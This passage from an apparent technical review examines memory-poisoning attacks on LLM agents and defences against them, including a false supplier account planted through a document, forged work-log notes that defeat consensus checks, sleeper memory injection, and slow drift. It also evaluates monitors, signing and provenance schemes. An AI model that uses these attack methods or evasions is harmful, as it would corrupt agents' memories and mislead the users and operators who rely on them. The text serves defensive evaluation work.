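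However, all 2,520 sessions in the test set were poisoned. They came from nine open models under seven defence settings, including one with no defence. In 1,919 sessions the agent emailed an outsider, and in the other 601 a defence or a refusal prevented it. The AUROC of 0.990 is therefore the probability that the classifier ranks a random successful attack above a random unsuccessful one. It doesn't measure how well the classifier separates poisoned sessions from clean ones.

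That was an easier task, because few of the unsuccessful sessions contained a recall before a send. A single rule that flagged every session with the signature caught 1,879 of the 1,919 successes, or 97.9%, and flagged 40 of the 601 failures, or 6.7%. For a rule that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of successes it flags and the share of failures it leaves alone:

$$\frac{0.979 + 0.933}{2} = 0.956$$

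The classifier's other 18 features raised this by about 0.034.

Even that gain is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on new kinds of behaviour. Leong used cross-validation, splitting the sessions into five groups and testing the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. But the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, so for 2,517 of them the training groups included a session with the same features. When Leong replaced the classifier with a lookup table that stored the most common outcome for each combination, the AUROC was also 0.990.

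The classifier had in effect memorised 22 patterns, and its accuracy fell to 76.2% when Leong kept all sessions with a given combination out of the training data. Always predicting "success" would have been just as accurate, because successful attacks made up 76.2% of the whole set.

A second check left one defence setting at a time out of the training data. The classifier's AUROC on the omitted setting was 1.000 for five of the seven settings. It fell to 0.438, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, for the setting in which Leong had removed the recall tool. There, one model had reached the rule another way, so its attacks included no recall for the classifier to use. These results fit the argument about retrieval observability, although the perfect scores again come from comparing successful attacks with unsuccessful ones.

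### Harmless agents recall things too

An agent with a memory should use it before writing to someone, for example by looking up a colleague's preferred address before sending an email. In a test of 13 models across 4,160 sessions, Leong found a false positive rate between 24.7% and 57.6%.

The false-alarm rate depends on how often harmless work requires memory, because an agent that makes good use of its memory would set off the alarm almost every time. When the task called for a stored contact address, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled it before sending in 53 of 60 sessions, and Qwen2.5 32B did so in all 60. Leong also tried the rule in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, where it flagged all 39 attacks with GPT-4.1 and all 60 harmless sessions with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

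How many alarms would be correct depends on how common attacks are. Suppose there are $N$ sessions and a share $\pi$ of them are attacks. There are then $\pi N$ attacks and $(1-\pi)N$ harmless sessions. If the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, it flags $r\pi N$ attacks and $f(1-\pi)N$ harmless sessions. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels out:

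$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of 10,000 sessions are attacks, the rule flags about 98 of those 100 attacks, given its recall of 97.9%. At the lowest false positive rate, 24.7%, it also flags 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Its precision is therefore 98 out of 2,543 alarms, or 3.85%, the highest Leong reports. A security team would have to investigate about 26 alarms to find one attack, or 59 at the highest false positive rate.

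| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision at 24.7% FPR | Precision at 57.6% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.6% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 3.85% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many agent sessions involve a poisoned memory, so we don't know which row of the table applies. By the same formula, if 1% of sessions are attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. That is about 25 times lower than the best rate in Leong's test.

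In the set of poisoned sessions used to train the classifier, the same rule flagged 1,919 sessions, of which 1,879 were successful attacks, a precision of 97.9%. More than three-quarters of the sessions in that set were successful attacks, and none were clean. Normal use would include clean sessions and a smaller share of successful attacks.

The signature is also a poor predictor of whether an attack will work. Across models, the correlation between how often it appeared and the attack success rate was only 0.031. Some models left the signature in every session but never carried out the attack. Leong therefore describes it as a precondition of the attack, not a sign of malice.

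### Checking where the message goes

Checking the recipient as well still leaves many false alarms, because businesses regularly write to outsiders and an outside address is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Leong tested the check on 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation, and it flagged all of them. Combining it with the recall signature still left 45% flagged.

In an earlier version of the study, Leong recommended the signature as a pre-filter that would take little compute and pass suspicious sessions to the recipient check. Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation because the signature would flag a large share of harmless sessions, and the recipient check could not tell an attacker's address from a customer's.

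This result may be less discouraging for payments, which Leong didn't test. A firm emails new people every day but usually pays the same suppliers into the same accounts. A check against earlier payments would catch the false Harrow account, and suppliers change banks rarely enough that someone could confirm each change by phone. Such a check has to read the details of the tool call, whereas Leong's monitor uses only the tool's name and the call's position in the sequence.

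### Logging retrieval as its own event

A developer can add the missing recall to the record by having the framework log each memory search it performs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, already defines separate event types for retrieval and memory operations, and existing tools record them automatically for common retrieval frameworks. The log would then include the search that supplied the attacker's address, even though the agent did not initiate that search.

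The developer would also have to configure the detector to recognise the new event. When Leong used a memory tool with a different name, the trained classifier detected none of 51 successful attacks, because it counted only calls to the old tool. After Leong configured it to treat the two names as equivalent, it detected 46.

The extra event makes a silent retrieval visible, but it cannot distinguish an attack from normal use. It could even make the simple rule worse. If a framework searches memory at the start of every request, a retrieval precedes every email, and the rule flags every session in which the agent sends one. Recall and the false positive rate are then both 100%. With these values, the formula gives a precision of $\pi$, so an alarm provides the security team with no new information.

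The event is more useful if it identifies each record and includes the returned text. In Leong's experiments, the agent recalled something in 15 of the 108 Gemini sessions where the rule was in the prompt but not in the store. Judging by the log of tool names, the agent appeared to have consulted memory about the email in all 15. The returned values showed that 10 recalls had produced only unrelated facts and four had produced nothing. In the remaining session, the agent had saved the rule to the store and then read it back.

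If the log included record identities, Harrow's customer could list in April exactly which memories the assistant had received on 23 March. That would narrow the search for the false record, and a counterfactual replay could then test the candidates. An account number that appeared in both a retrieved record and a payment would be a strong lead, but it would not show that the account was false, because a correct record would also match its payment.

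### Attacks that take several sessions to show

Leong's classifier uses only the log of the session in which the email goes out, but some attacks develop more slowly. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied how an agent's behaviour changes over time, using the 2,614 simulated attack sequences that Homeland Security News Wire reported on. The Regina researcher's longer account in The Conversation, republished by the South African site Stuff, lists four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

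Some of these attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of an interaction. An agent could also look more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before the attack took effect. The article is evidence that late attacks exist, but it gives no detection rates for the different stages, so we can't use it to estimate how many attacks a given monitor would miss or for how long.

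Backdoors and slow drift need different monitoring. An agent with a backdoor may behave exactly like a clean one until the trigger arrives, and if so, its action log will show no sign of the backdoor before then. Only inspecting the memory store could reveal the poisoned memory earlier. Slow drift changes behaviour gradually, but each change may be too small to set off an alarm.

Suppose an assistant may pay invoices of up to £500 without approval, and a series of false memories raises that limit by 10% a week. After eight weeks the limit is £1,072. A monitor that compares each week's limit with the previous week's detects a 10% change every time and may treat that as normal, while one that compares it with the original £500 detects that the limit has more than doubled. However, someone would have to update the second monitor whenever the firm raised the limit for good reasons.

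The Regina researcher recommends following an agent across a whole sequence of interactions. Neither one clean result soon after a suspicious document arrives nor a fall in the agent's apparent risk should end the inquiry. But more checks mean more chances of a false alarm. If errors were independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% per session would raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-session sequences. A monitor for long sequences therefore needs a threshold set on whole harmless sequences.

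Testing such monitors would require long, realistic histories with both poisoned and harmless memories. In their MemoryDojo tests, Yang and colleagues found that a single poisoned observation could affect later sessions, and that the effect varied widely between memory systems. Attacks that insert poison more than once in a sequence and a systematic comparison of defences both bear directly on slow drift, but Yang and colleagues leave them to future work.

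## What does a blocking control stop, and what does attack success rate leave out?

A blocking control acts without waiting for someone to respond to an alarm. It can refuse to store a record at the write step. At the read step, it can withhold a record that a search has returned, or add prompt text that outweighs the record.

A control that refuses a record at the write step keeps it from spreading into summaries and copies, but it must judge the record before anyone knows which request will use it. On 2 March, for example, nobody has asked the assistant to pay Harrow Paper. A control that acts at retrieval, on 23 March, can compare the false account number with the invoice and with the other records from the same search, but by then the record has been in the store for three weeks. Researchers usually judge both kinds of control by how much they lower the attack success rate (ASR).

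### Comparing retrieved memories with one another

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, propose a control for the read step. They assume that most stored records are honest, so a poisoned record should lead the agent to a different conclusion from the others. The check has three steps:

1. The search returns four records. For each one, a language model works out how to handle the request with only that record to go on, and condenses the reasoning into a chain of entities and relations, such as "Harrow invoice, pay into, account A".
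2. A judge model reads all four chains and writes a plan that reflects what most of them have in common.
3. The judge compares each chain with that plan, and the software withholds any record whose chain disagrees.

A-MemGuard also saves every rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store of past mistakes. Before the agent acts, the software searches the store for lessons that resemble the agent's plan. If it finds any, the agent has to revise the plan using those lessons. This is meant to break a cycle in which an agent stores its own wrong answers and later treats them as precedents.

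The table shows results against AgentPoison on the hospital-records agent, with two language models and two search methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with A-MemGuard.

| Model and search method | ASR at retrieval | ASR for the final effect | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
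| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

*A-MemGuard* reports in its abstract and ICML conference listing that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. In this test, that figure holds for retrieval, but the final effect fell by 64% to 94%. On a question-answering agent, the final effect fell by only 11% to 36%. Against a MINJA-style attack, the attack success rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama, a relative cut of over 60% in both cases.

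Both pages also describe the loss of utility as minimal. A-MemGuard kept higher accuracy than the three other defences in every comparison, but that is a weak test, since one of them cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83% to 19%. Compared with no defence, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy by about 12 points in one hospital-records setting and 10 in another, and raised it by 6 to 14 points in three of four question-answering settings. Most of the hospital-records percentages are multiples of 1/47, which suggests a test of 47 tasks, so one task would change a rate by about two points.

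The comparison works better with more records. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of retrieved memories from two to eight, the ASR for the final effect fell from 42% to 4%. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when there is only one record, and so nothing to compare. If the search returns only the false Harrow record, the agent receives it unchecked.

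The opposite problem arises if Harrow really has moved its account and the search returns one new record and three old ones. The software would withhold the new record as the outlier, and could store a lesson that paying the correct account is a mistake to avoid.

### When forged records are the majority

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack that defeats this kind of comparison. The attacker, who can write to the store, adds notes that look like the agent's own work log and falsely records in them that a safety check has already taken place. The attacker then adds more notes that cite the earlier ones. After ten rounds, the forged notes are consistent with one another and form the consensus. On a hospital-records agent protected by A-MemGuard, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials, whether A-MemGuard used simple rules or a language-model judge.

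SENTINEL, the defence proposed in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, examines each note on its own in five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects notes that contain openly suspicious words, such as an order to skip a step.
2. A labelling step gives each note a taint value according to its declared source: 0 for the system or the agent itself, 0.4 for tools and outside sources, and 1.0 for unknown sources.
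3. A threshold rejects notes whose taint is too high.
4. A second screen looks for more suspicious patterns and computes a risk score from the taint.
5. The Reasoning Guard checks whether a note that resembles the agent's reasoning is a forgery.

The Reasoning Guard combines five signals. It checks whether a note from outside imitates an internal log, whether it cites more earlier runs than the store contains, and how many stock phrases it uses. It also looks for claims of a perfect record over many runs and for openings typical of the forged notes. Each signal scores between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.2. The guard rejects a note if the weighted total exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three signals to score above zero.

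With SENTINEL running, the ASR on the hospital-records agent fell from 100% to 0% for three language models. It fell from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% on a shopping agent. When the researchers removed one layer at a time, the ASR rose to 100% without the Reasoning Guard but did not change when they removed any other layer. The Reasoning Guard alone was enough to keep it at 0%. The source labels had no effect because the attacker could declare each note to be the agent's own. A store that enforces provenance would have to prevent this.

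These results are less general than they look because the researchers drew up the list of stock phrases from the attack's own templates, and the forged notes in the test came from a small pool of those templates. A preliminary test found no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased them.

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless notes. By the formula Leong used for exceptions, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate is about 1.2%. But 300 of those notes came from agents that began with clean memories and so had little history to cite. An agent that had processed the same kind of import for a year might truthfully write that a step had worked in hundreds of earlier runs, which is close to what the guard treats as a sign of forgery.

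### What the agent would have done anyway

Unlike most other studies, the SENTINEL study measures a differential attack success rate (ASR). It runs each task twice, once with an empty memory and once after the attack, and counts the attack as successful only if the agent behaved safely in the clean run and did what the attacker wanted in the poisoned run.

A plain attack success rate (ASR) also counts bad behaviour that the attack did not cause. Suppose an agent imports 100 batches of patient data. It skips validation for 15 of them with a clean memory, and for those 15 plus another 45 with a poisoned memory. The plain ASR is 60%. The differential ASR is 45%, because it excludes the batches the agent also skipped with a clean memory. A defence that removed every poisoned record would reduce the differential ASR to zero but the plain ASR only to 15%.

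This may explain the gap in A-MemGuard's results, where poisoned retrieval fell to about 2% but the final effect still occurred in 36% of tasks. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that groups the reasoning chains by their embeddings instead of asking a judge. At one setting, retrieval success was zero but the ASR for the final effect was 34%. Some of the attacks counted as successful could be ordinary failures by the agent. Alternatively, some poison may have reached the agent without being recorded, because Chen and colleagues' strict rule for counting retrievals in this attack would score a mixture of poisoned and harmless records as zero. Running the same tasks with a clean memory would help to show which explanation is right.

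A differential ASR can still overcount if the agent's behaviour varies by chance. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent skips validation, whatever its memory contains. The probability that it behaves safely in the clean run and unsafely in the poisoned one is

$$(1-p)\,p$$

With $p = 0.2$, the differential ASR would be 16% for an attack that had no effect. SENTINEL used the same random seeds for both runs, which reduces this problem but may not remove it when the model runs on a provider's servers. Subtracting the clean rate of unsafe behaviour from the poisoned rate would give zero on average in this example.

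Another weakness is that the agent's memory is empty in the clean run, so the two runs differ in more than whether the memory is poisoned. Giving the agent an equal number of harmless notes in the clean run would better isolate the effect of the forgery.

### Telling an assistant what not to remember

Developers can also try to block a bad memory by instructing the model not to write it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Memory* against what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. Text hidden in the document leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

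The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories, of which 500 were meant to affect conversation and 200 to affect actions such as uploading files. They tested six models and measured three stages:

- The injection rate (IR) is the share of all attempts in which the assistant writes a memory that preserves the attacker's meaning, according to a language-model judge. Writing some other memory doesn't count.
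- The retrieval rate is the share of injected memories that come back in a later session.
- The adversarial usage rate is the share of later sessions in which the memory affects the assistant's behaviour, given that it has been retrieved.

To test the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues placed the same 400 false memories in each model's store, because some models had written too few to test. Retrieval rates were between 90% and 98% when the later request was related to the false memory, and at most 18% when it was unrelated. For related requests, usage rates were 42% to 85% for conversation and 60% to 89% for actions. The introduction gives 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it is the usage rate.

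Measuring the stages separately shows where each model is weak. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory, it wrote only 6.5% of the false memories meant to affect actions. But once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Almost all of its protection was at the write step, so it would be exposed to a false memory that arrived by another route, such as a shared store.

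The researchers then tried four defences that change only the prompt. Naive hardening adds an instruction not to form memories from outside text. GEPA hardening automatically improves that instruction through repeated rounds against attacks. Spotlighting puts tags around outside text and adds a strict instruction not to remember anything between the tags. The fourth combines naive hardening with spotlighting.

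They tested each defence against the original attack and an adaptive version, which they optimised with access to the defended prompt. The table gives injection rates for the false memories about conversation. The defended columns show the original attack first and the adaptive version second.

| Model | No defence | GEPA hardening | Hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
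| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

Both defences nearly eliminated poisoned writes for Claude and Gemini. For Kimi with GEPA hardening, the injection rate was 6.2% under the original attack but rose to 64.6% when the attack adapted. DeepSeek's injection rate under the adapted attack is 25.2% in the paper's table and 21.8% in its text, but on either figure, testing with the original attack greatly understated the risk.

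No single prompt was best for every model. The clearest example is naive hardening, which reduced Gemini's injection rate to zero against the original attack but left GPT-5.4's at 96.8%. Combining hardening with spotlighting worked for Kimi but failed for DeepSeek, while under adaptive attack GEPA hardening did better on DeepSeek than on Kimi. A developer who changes the model therefore has to repeat the tests.

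In several cells the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the original. An attacker can choose whichever works better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate, though it covers only the attacks the researchers found.

The defence tests also covered only assistants that write their own memories. Some products use a separate memory manager, which reads the conversation and decides what to store. With such a manager and no defence, the attack on conversation memories still succeeded in 75% of attempts on GPT-5.5. Instructions to the assistant may not affect what the manager writes.

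Pulipaka and colleagues checked that naive and GEPA hardening still let the models save a memory when a user asked directly. This check doesn't cover saving facts that an assistant should learn from documents.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live web interfaces, where it succeeded in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often an arbitrary attempt would succeed.

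### Detecting the same attack before anything is written

Pulipaka and colleagues tested two detectors on this attack as well. The first is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a document. It reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. The best probes that used a single layer of each model had AUROCs from 0.93 to 0.99.

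Choosing a threshold is still difficult with an AUROC of 0.95. By the same bell-curve calculation as for MEMSAD, the average poisoned document would score 2.33 standard deviations above the average clean one. A threshold that flagged 1% of clean documents would sit at that same score, so the probe would catch only half of the poisoned ones.

A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a customer using GPT-5.5 through an online service doesn't have. A probe trained on one model also can't simply be reused on another. With a basic method for matching the two models' internal numbers, the AUROC was 0.48–0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's numbers to align with the other's raised the AUROC to 0.74–0.85 for nearly all pairs.

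The probe was trained to recognise documents containing an attack, whether or not it would succeed. In a small test, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models examined, gave the hidden text some attention but stored none of the false memories. Flagging those documents would be correct detection but would prevent no harm.

The other detector is a document scanner, a language model that finds the hidden text and removes it before the assistant opens the document. The best one, based on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating that text. This score can't be compared directly with the injection rates for the prompt defences, because it measures locating the text rather than preventing a write. To choose between the scanner and the prompt defences, a developer would need the injection rate after scanning and the amount of harmless text the scanner removes.

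### How strict a write policy should be

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, the source of the pair of judges described earlier, examines this trade-off across three increasingly strict write policies. Its defence, AM-Sentry, combines one of these policies with an optional screen at the read step. The researchers sent 16 attacks by email or calendar invitation to five memory systems, each running on four language models. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks entered memory, and on average they changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

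Under the most lenient policy, a judge checks only whether a memory will be useful. With GPT-5.4-mini, this policy admitted about 97% of the poisoned memories. That is unsurprising, because a false workflow or address would be useful if it were true.

The middle policy asks the judge for four scores between 0 and 1: future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, how risky this type of memory is $t$, and how identifiable its source is $o$. It then computes

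$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

and admits the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. The false Harrow record shows a flaw in this rule. Suppose the judge rates it essential ($u = 1$) but unreliable ($r = 0$), and the sender is untrusted ($o = 0.2$). The policy gives contact information a type score of only 0.1, and a supplier's bank details would probably fall into that category. Then $U = 0.6$ and $V = 0.08$, so the policy admits the record. In fact, no contact detail can have a $V$ above 0.1, whoever sends it. Yet the main illustration of the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much* is an email giving a false new address for a colleague.

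The strictest policy rejects any memory that the judge rates as likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, before weighing its other qualities. With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini as judges, the admission rate for poisoned memories fell to an average of 15%, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B it was still 77%. Adding the read-step screen, which checks each retrieved memory against the current request and its source, reduced the overall ASR to below 12% on average for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama.

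The researchers measured what agents lost by giving them a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then testing recall and tool use. On the memory system they report in most detail, a score for word overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the strictest policy or the screen, and there was almost no loss with DeepSeek. Results on another system, ExpeL, got worse as the policies became stricter. With Llama as judge, even the most lenient policy blocked useful and poisoned memories indiscriminately.

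The small average loss is encouraging, but the loss may be larger on facts that change. The reported scores average results on changed facts, such as deadlines and meetings, with results on facts that stayed the same. Reporting how many true changes reached memory would show this loss directly.

Detection also depends on how an attack is worded. The researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injections in their emails, and it caught 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite statements. They report AM-Sentry's results for the polite versions, which are the harder test, but they did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

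### Two zeros with different causes

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that gives each candidate memory a trust score. The score combines checks on the generated code, its relevance to the question and known attack patterns. It also uses the dataset's correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have in normal use. The filter stores memories with high scores and gradually lowers the trust of old ones.

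With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate memories it received, so no memories entered the store, poisoned or not. An earlier check may have stopped most of the 101 attack queries, since the filter itself blocked only two.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 poisoned and 28 harmless, and gave each one the maximum trust score of 1.0. Because the scores were identical, no threshold could have separated the poisoned candidates from the harmless ones, and the screen at the read step would have let all 82 through. The poisoned queries contained plausible reasons for treating one patient's records as another's, and the model accepted them.

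Sunil and colleagues also tested how existing memories affect MINJA when no filter is running. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When they added six correct memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama. All the trials used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that tests on empty stores can greatly exaggerate the danger to an agent that has been in use for a long time.

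They can also include in a defence's measured effect protection that ordinary memories would have provided. A fair test would start the defended and undefended agents with the same realistic memory store.

On GPT-4o-mini, the correct memories crowded out the poison, and the injection success rate fell from 100% to about 27%. On Llama, the injection success rate stayed above 99%, even though the final attack success rate was zero. The poison had entered the agent's memory, but the agent followed the correct examples instead.

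The filter that rejected everything and the Llama agent that accepted almost every attack would both have an ASR of zero. But the filter left its agent with no benefit from long-term memory, while the Llama agent held poison that could become active under different conditions. When Sunil and colleagues had the Llama agent retrieve ten memories instead of three, its ASR rose from 0% to 27%.

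## Can the memory store enforce which records are trusted?

SENTINEL's source labels had no effect because the attacker could choose them. A label is useful only if the memory software assigns it based on the channel the record came through, such as a user's login, an authenticated tool or a web page, and whoever wrote the record cannot change it. The store can then treat a record according to its origin, regardless of its wording.

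A record's origin matters most when its wording shows no sign of an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. It used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, for example that a user with 20 Spotify playlists has 15. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store but cut the assistant's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

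Aegis screens the content of every memory before storing it, and it refused none of the 360. With a language-model classifier, the same screening caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections, with a false positive rate of 3.5% on harmless text full of suspicious words. Without the classifier, it caught 62.0%, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The abstract pairs the 83.2% with the 1.5%, although the two figures come from different versions.

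### When trust is part of the ranking

Aegis also takes origin into account when it ranks search results. Each record's score is a weighted sum that includes its similarity to the request and a trust value, which is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. With weights $w_s$ for similarity and $w_t$ for trust, an untrusted record outranks a trusted one, other things being equal, only if its similarity is higher by more than

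$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Aegis came with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false memories were worded like the questions, so they scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence. That was more than the margin, so the trust value hardly mattered. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. The table shows the assistant's accuracy.

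| Contents of the store | Trust ignored | $w_t = 0.15$ | $w_t = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories untrusted, all others trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| As above, but with many harmless memories also untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers are untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

In the last row, the higher weight kept every record containing an answer out of the search results, so the assistant nearly always said it didn't know. The 70.0% in the middle row overstates performance because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so excluding them only removed distractions.

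Karunanidhi describes the higher weight as a hard exclusion of untrusted records, but in the first row's test the attacker's false memories still made up 8.8% of the search results, down from 20%. Their close match to the questions helped them stay in the results despite a penalty that excluded all the true answers in the other test. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of results that untrusted records may fill, but has not built or tested this.

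### What a signature guarantees

A store can also reject records that did not come through an approved route. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) does this with a signing service that holds a secret key. When the agent's software writes a record, the service computes a tag from the text, session, time and key. At retrieval, the software checks the tag and drops any record whose tag doesn't match.

An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key has at most a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of producing a valid tag. This assumes that the key stays secret and that the attacker cannot use the signing service. Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, but each replacement invalidates all earlier memories.

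Sharma tested the design on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company. Without a defence, false policies written directly to the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials. Signing reduced this to zero. But when a legitimate user entered the false policy, signing alone left the success rate at 93% to 100%. Each rate comes from a single run of the 15 questions, but the difference between zero and at least 93% is clear enough.

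The false Harrow Paper record belongs with the second group because the attacker never touches the database. On 2 March the assistant reads the document, its own software writes the record, and the signing service gives the record a valid tag.

SMSR has a second component for this case. It retrieves 20 records and draws five at random for the model to answer from, then repeats the draw until it has five answers. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user gets. If one of the 20 records is false, it has a one in four chance of being in each draw. The probability that it appears in at least three of the five is

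$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\left(\tfrac14\right)^{i}\left(\tfrac34\right)^{5-i} = 10.4\%$$

Sharma presents this as an upper limit on the ASR. The limit rises quickly as the attacker adds records, especially in a small store.

| False records | Limit, 20 retrieved | Measured ASR | Limit, small store | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
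| 3 | 68.4% | not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The small store held ten legitimate records plus the false ones. In a separate test, closer to the Harrow case, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the false record itself. The attack success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials.

The proof has a gap. It assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes, but with three possible labels, two malicious votes can tie with two correct ones. The published algorithm gives no rule for ties.

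A defence with a proven limit can also let through more attacks in a test than one without. SMSR let through 8.0% of attacks, while a simplified A-MemGuard, which has no proven limit, let through 3.8% in the same test. A-MemGuard may have blocked more attacks by discarding memory, since it falls back on the model's own knowledge whenever memory changes the answer.

The voting can also filter out true records. If Harrow really changes banks and only one of the 20 records shows it, that record also has just a 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the draws. Sharma reports that correct answers to harmless questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the 80 trials were spread over four settings, so the difference may be a single answer. Questions answered by only one record would be a better test.

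### When a summary loses its source

Suppose one night in March the memory software merges its notes on Harrow into a supplier profile with delivery days, a contact name and the false account number. The software signs the profile as the agent's own work and drops the reference to the document. On 23 March the search returns the profile. Its signature is valid, and nothing in it shows that the account number came from outside.

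Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, keep that connection. Each writer has a separate key, and every new record stores links to the records that the model had in view when it wrote it. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how much the older record influenced the new one. Records also have a distrust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content. A new record $c$ takes the highest level among the parent records $p$ whose links exceed a threshold $\tau$:

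$$\text{level}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,]\cdot\text{level}(p)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the link exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every link on the way exceeds $\tau$.

The Harrow profile shows why that condition matters. The false record has level 3, and the other notes in the merger have level 0. If a language model estimates the weights, it might give the false record only 0.2, because the record supplied one line of a long profile. With $\tau$ at 0.3, the link wouldn't count and the profile would become trusted. Ouyang and Hou found the same failure in a test with these two values.

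Long chains of summaries can fail in a similar way. In a scripted example, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each summary. By the fifth link it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the label disappears.

If no link exceeds the threshold, the record counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative, but for security it is the permissive choice. When the connection to the judge model fails, the software assigns a low weight. The paper describes this as safe, but under the formula a low weight removes the link, which can make an untrusted record trusted by default.

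An operator can avoid weak links by giving every record in view a weight of 1. The whole Harrow profile would then be untrusted, including its true statements. Stricter settings also block sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parents, but in the tests this stopped a legitimate reminder that the user had stored directly.

Ouyang and Hou tested a case much like Harrow's, in which the agent summarises a vendor's document into memory and a later session retrieves only the summary. With no defence, or with signatures alone, the agent sent an email that it shouldn't have. MemLineage blocked the email. A script stood in for the language model, so this test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would succeed with a real model. The tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex made the unsafe call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none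 of 20 with MemLineage. The second result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

### Limiting what a record may authorise

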